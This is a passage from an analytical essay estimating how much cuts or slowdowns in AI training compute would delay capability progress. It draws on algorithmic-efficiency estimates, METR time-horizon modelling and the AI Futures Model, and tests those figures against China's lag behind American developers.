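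AI capability wouldn't fall in the meantime, because developers would still have the models they had already trained and could go on training them. But a new algorithm improves an existing model only if developers train the model further with it, which takes longer with fewer chips. If the algorithm requires training a new model from scratch, a developer that has lost 90% of its training compute needs ten times as long for a run of the same size.

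### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. They used the time horizon, a measure by the AI evaluation organisation METR of how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. They calculated how much of the growth in time horizon came from larger training runs and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so the delay from a 90% cut could be between eight months and nearly three and a half years.

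Their central figure closely matches one that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. The AI Futures Project assumes faster progress, perhaps tenfold a year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in chips after 12 months.

Estimates differ partly because some researchers measure only gains in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Whitfill and his co-authors also include gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Leaving out the later stages matters more than it used to, because pre-training now takes a small share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training took 67% of the two companies' combined compute in early 2024 and will take only 7% by late 2026.

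Training on the outputs of larger models can also inflate estimates of efficiency growth. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 14 months earlier, and scored nearly ten points higher on Epoch AI's index. That implies efficiency grew more than fourfold in a year. But if OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on answers from its larger models, some of the gain came from the compute it had used to train those models.

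### How fewer chips would slow algorithmic progress

The delay formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after the cut. They probably wouldn't, because many improvements only help in large training runs. Researchers at MIT FutureTech compared LSTMs, an older design for language models, with modern transformers. The transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a 20,000-fold gain, though that scale is far beyond the data. If efficiency depends this much on scale, some of the measured progress came from companies building larger models and would stop if they could no longer scale up. In discussions of Plan A and of compute limits, participants have guessed that between 50% and 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute in some way.

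Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Qian says a shortage of compute leaves researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to experiment. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

Based on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute for experiments multiplies research effort by about 2.5. If the same relationship holds in reverse, a 90% cut in compute for experiments would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5, and a 50% cut by a factor of 1.3. The table shows how many months algorithms would then need to make up for each cut, assuming that experiments lose the same share of compute as other training.

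| Growth in efficiency before the cut | 50% cut, progress unaffected | 50% cut, progress slowed | 90% cut, progress unaffected | 90% cut, progress slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 12 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| 3-fold a year | 7.6 | 10 | 25 | 63 |
| 6-fold a year | 4.6 | 6.1 | 15 | 39 |
| 10-fold a year | 3.6 | 4.8 | 12 | 30 |

With slower progress, the delay from a 90% cut at threefold growth rises from about two years to more than five. The delay from a 50% cut rises by only a few months. The adjustment doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, however, because research on toy models needs so few chips that even a 90% cut would hardly affect it.

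### Compute growth and METR's time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues went further and assumed that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. Write H for the time horizon, A for algorithmic efficiency, C for training compute and X for experiment compute. Their model has two equations:

H = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · X^λ

In the first, the time horizon depends only on algorithm-adjusted compute. In the second, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. If training compute grows at the same rate as experiment compute, the result is:

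growth rate of H = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate. In this model, both growth rates can be steady only if γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

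To test whether γ is constant, they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation among the 30 results, after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level.

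The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same data, which is an inefficient way to use a large training budget. When the researchers counted only the compute that an efficient run would have needed, the share explained rose to 95%. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remained.

Their estimate of γ is about 0.45. If algorithms stayed the same, a model trained on half the compute would therefore have 73% of the original time horizon, and a model trained on a tenth would have 35%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, these losses equal about three and eleven months of progress.

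The paper forecasts the effects of slower growth in compute, which could happen without any treaty. It uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

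The forecasts are more sensitive to some assumptions than to others. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When they assumed that the flattening among the largest models would continue, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

In this model, limiting new chips matters more than destroying existing ones. If compute fell by 90% and then resumed its old growth rate from the lower level, progress would end up about 17 months behind, which is how long compute takes to grow tenfold if it grows fivefold a year. If compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would improve more and more slowly, and the time horizon would eventually almost stop growing.

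That conclusion assumes that only compute drives algorithmic progress, which the authors call contestable. Under this assumption, AI systems cannot speed up algorithmic progress by doing research. The model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms on existing chips and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If one began, the forecasts would no longer apply, and the remaining chips might be enough.

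METR expected a smaller effect from compute in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which the forecasts build on. It predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, but companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Growth has since sped up, and METR reported in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Unless the growth of compute has also more than doubled, the horizon and compute no longer rise in the fixed proportion that the model requires.

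### Estimates from the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, allows for AI helping with research. But more coding labour can increase research effort to at most 15 times its original level, because experiments still need chips. With Kokotajlo's settings and no limit on compute, an AI system that can take over coding from human researchers arrives in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.3 years later.

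If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039, so progress towards it is about four times slower. Getting from there to superintelligence takes more than five years. A pause at the start of 2029 achieves much less, because developers would already have much larger stocks of chips, which a pause in growth leaves in place. The automated coder then arrives in March 2031, about 2.2 years after the pause starts, instead of 1.2 years without a pause. The step to superintelligence still takes about three times as long as it would have.

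The project has also modelled removing 90% of a company's research and development compute and freezing the rest. Progress between the same two levels of capability was about six times slower in the median case than if the company's compute were frozen with none removed, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A cut two years before the automated coder made progress about five times slower.

The result depends on k, the factor by which the cut directly slows research, and on how quickly ideas become harder to find, which β again measures. The approximate slowdown is:

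N = k^(1/(1+β)) · 10^(β/(1+β))

With k at 2.5, the slowdown N is 2.5 if ideas don't get harder to find and approaches 10 if they get harder very quickly. N exceeds k when ideas get harder to find because a company with fewer chips needs better algorithms to reach each level of capability, so it has to find the harder ideas sooner. N is 6 when β is about 1.7.

The actual delay could be longer or shorter than these results. The calculation treats all training as one continuous run, so it understates the delay if companies have to start new models from scratch. It also relies on researchers' guesses about how much they need experiments, and the current speed of software progress is very uncertain. The timing of an attack could matter even more. Another modeller, who borrowed the project's assumptions about software, estimated that a 90% loss of the leading developer's compute, combined with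 an attack on the supply chain, could delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The estimated delay fell to six months if the attack came shortly before training would have finished.

### China's lag as a test

China provides a rough check on these calculations, because its developers have worked with far fewer chips than their American rivals. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, the United States has about ten times as much compute, which gives it a lead of about seven months. For a tenfold shortfall, the delay formula gives 25 months if efficiency grows threefold a year and 15 months if it grows sixfold.

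Much of the discrepancy disappears once the calculation allows for growth in compute. The delay formula holds compute constant after a cut, but Chinese developers are also adding chips. Suppose that training compute grows g-fold a year in both countries and that both use the same algorithms. If the leader has D times as much compute, the follower's lag in years is:

t = ln D / (ln g + ln a)

The table gives the lag in months, using fivefold growth in compute for the last two columns.

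| American compute advantage | Constant compute, efficiency 3-fold | Constant compute, efficiency 6-fold | Growing compute, efficiency 3-fold | Growing compute, efficiency 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 21 | 13 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 25 | 15 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 16 times | 30 | 19 | 12 | 9.8 |

If the US has seven times as much compute as China, as Epoch AI's chip counts imply, China's lag is about what its shortage of compute would predict. If the American advantage is larger, the predicted lag is longer than the actual one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the advantage at roughly 16-fold and the lag at six and a half months, and cites an estimate that the compute gap alone should have put China about 13 months behind.

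The lag varies with the measure. Epoch AI found an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. Most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights.

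Some comparisons suggest an even smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model scored 3% below the best American one on the LiveBench test, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But the scores were 81.1 and 83.4, and a small difference near the top of a benchmark may correspond to a larger one on harder work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that a leading Chinese model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

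Published methods are part of why China isn't further behind. The second formula already assumes that both countries have the same algorithms, which is roughly true when companies publish their methods or researchers carry them between companies. Qian adds that Chinese and American laboratories largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, internet data. Without shared methods, Chinese developers would have to make the same discoveries with fewer experiments, and would probably lag by much more than the table shows.

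Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. An 80,000 Hours article reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. It also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap. Halving a lag that comes from a 16-fold disadvantage is worth as much as having four times as many chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but American federal agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't consider distillation the only explanation.

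Another possibility is that Chinese companies have more compute than the national ratios suggest. Besides using smuggled chips, they rent American chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the limits in the export rules. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the true ratio of American to Chinese compute is closer to seven than to 16, that would explain most of the puzzle without distillation. Restrictions on renting and distillation would better test both explanations. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as those restrictions tighten.

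The gap between individual companies could also be smaller than the gap between countries. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese developer with a quarter of its country's two million would have had. Estimates for individual models partly support this explanation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about four times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max but 16 times as much as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It describes the GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max figures as speculative. xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for a Qwen3 model that scored only two points lower, so developers in both countries clearly differ in how much they get from their compute.

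Chinese companies have other disadvantages, which makes it harder to tell how much of the lag comes from chips. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do.

China's experience is a better guide to a one-sided loss of chips than to a worldwide cut. A country that lost most of its chips in an attack could still copy published methods, rent chips abroad and train on the outputs of its rivals' models, unless those rivals prevented this. If every country cut its training compute by the same percentage, followers could still copy existing models, but the leaders would take longer to build better ones. So a worldwide cut would probably delay new capabilities by more than China's seven-month lag suggests.
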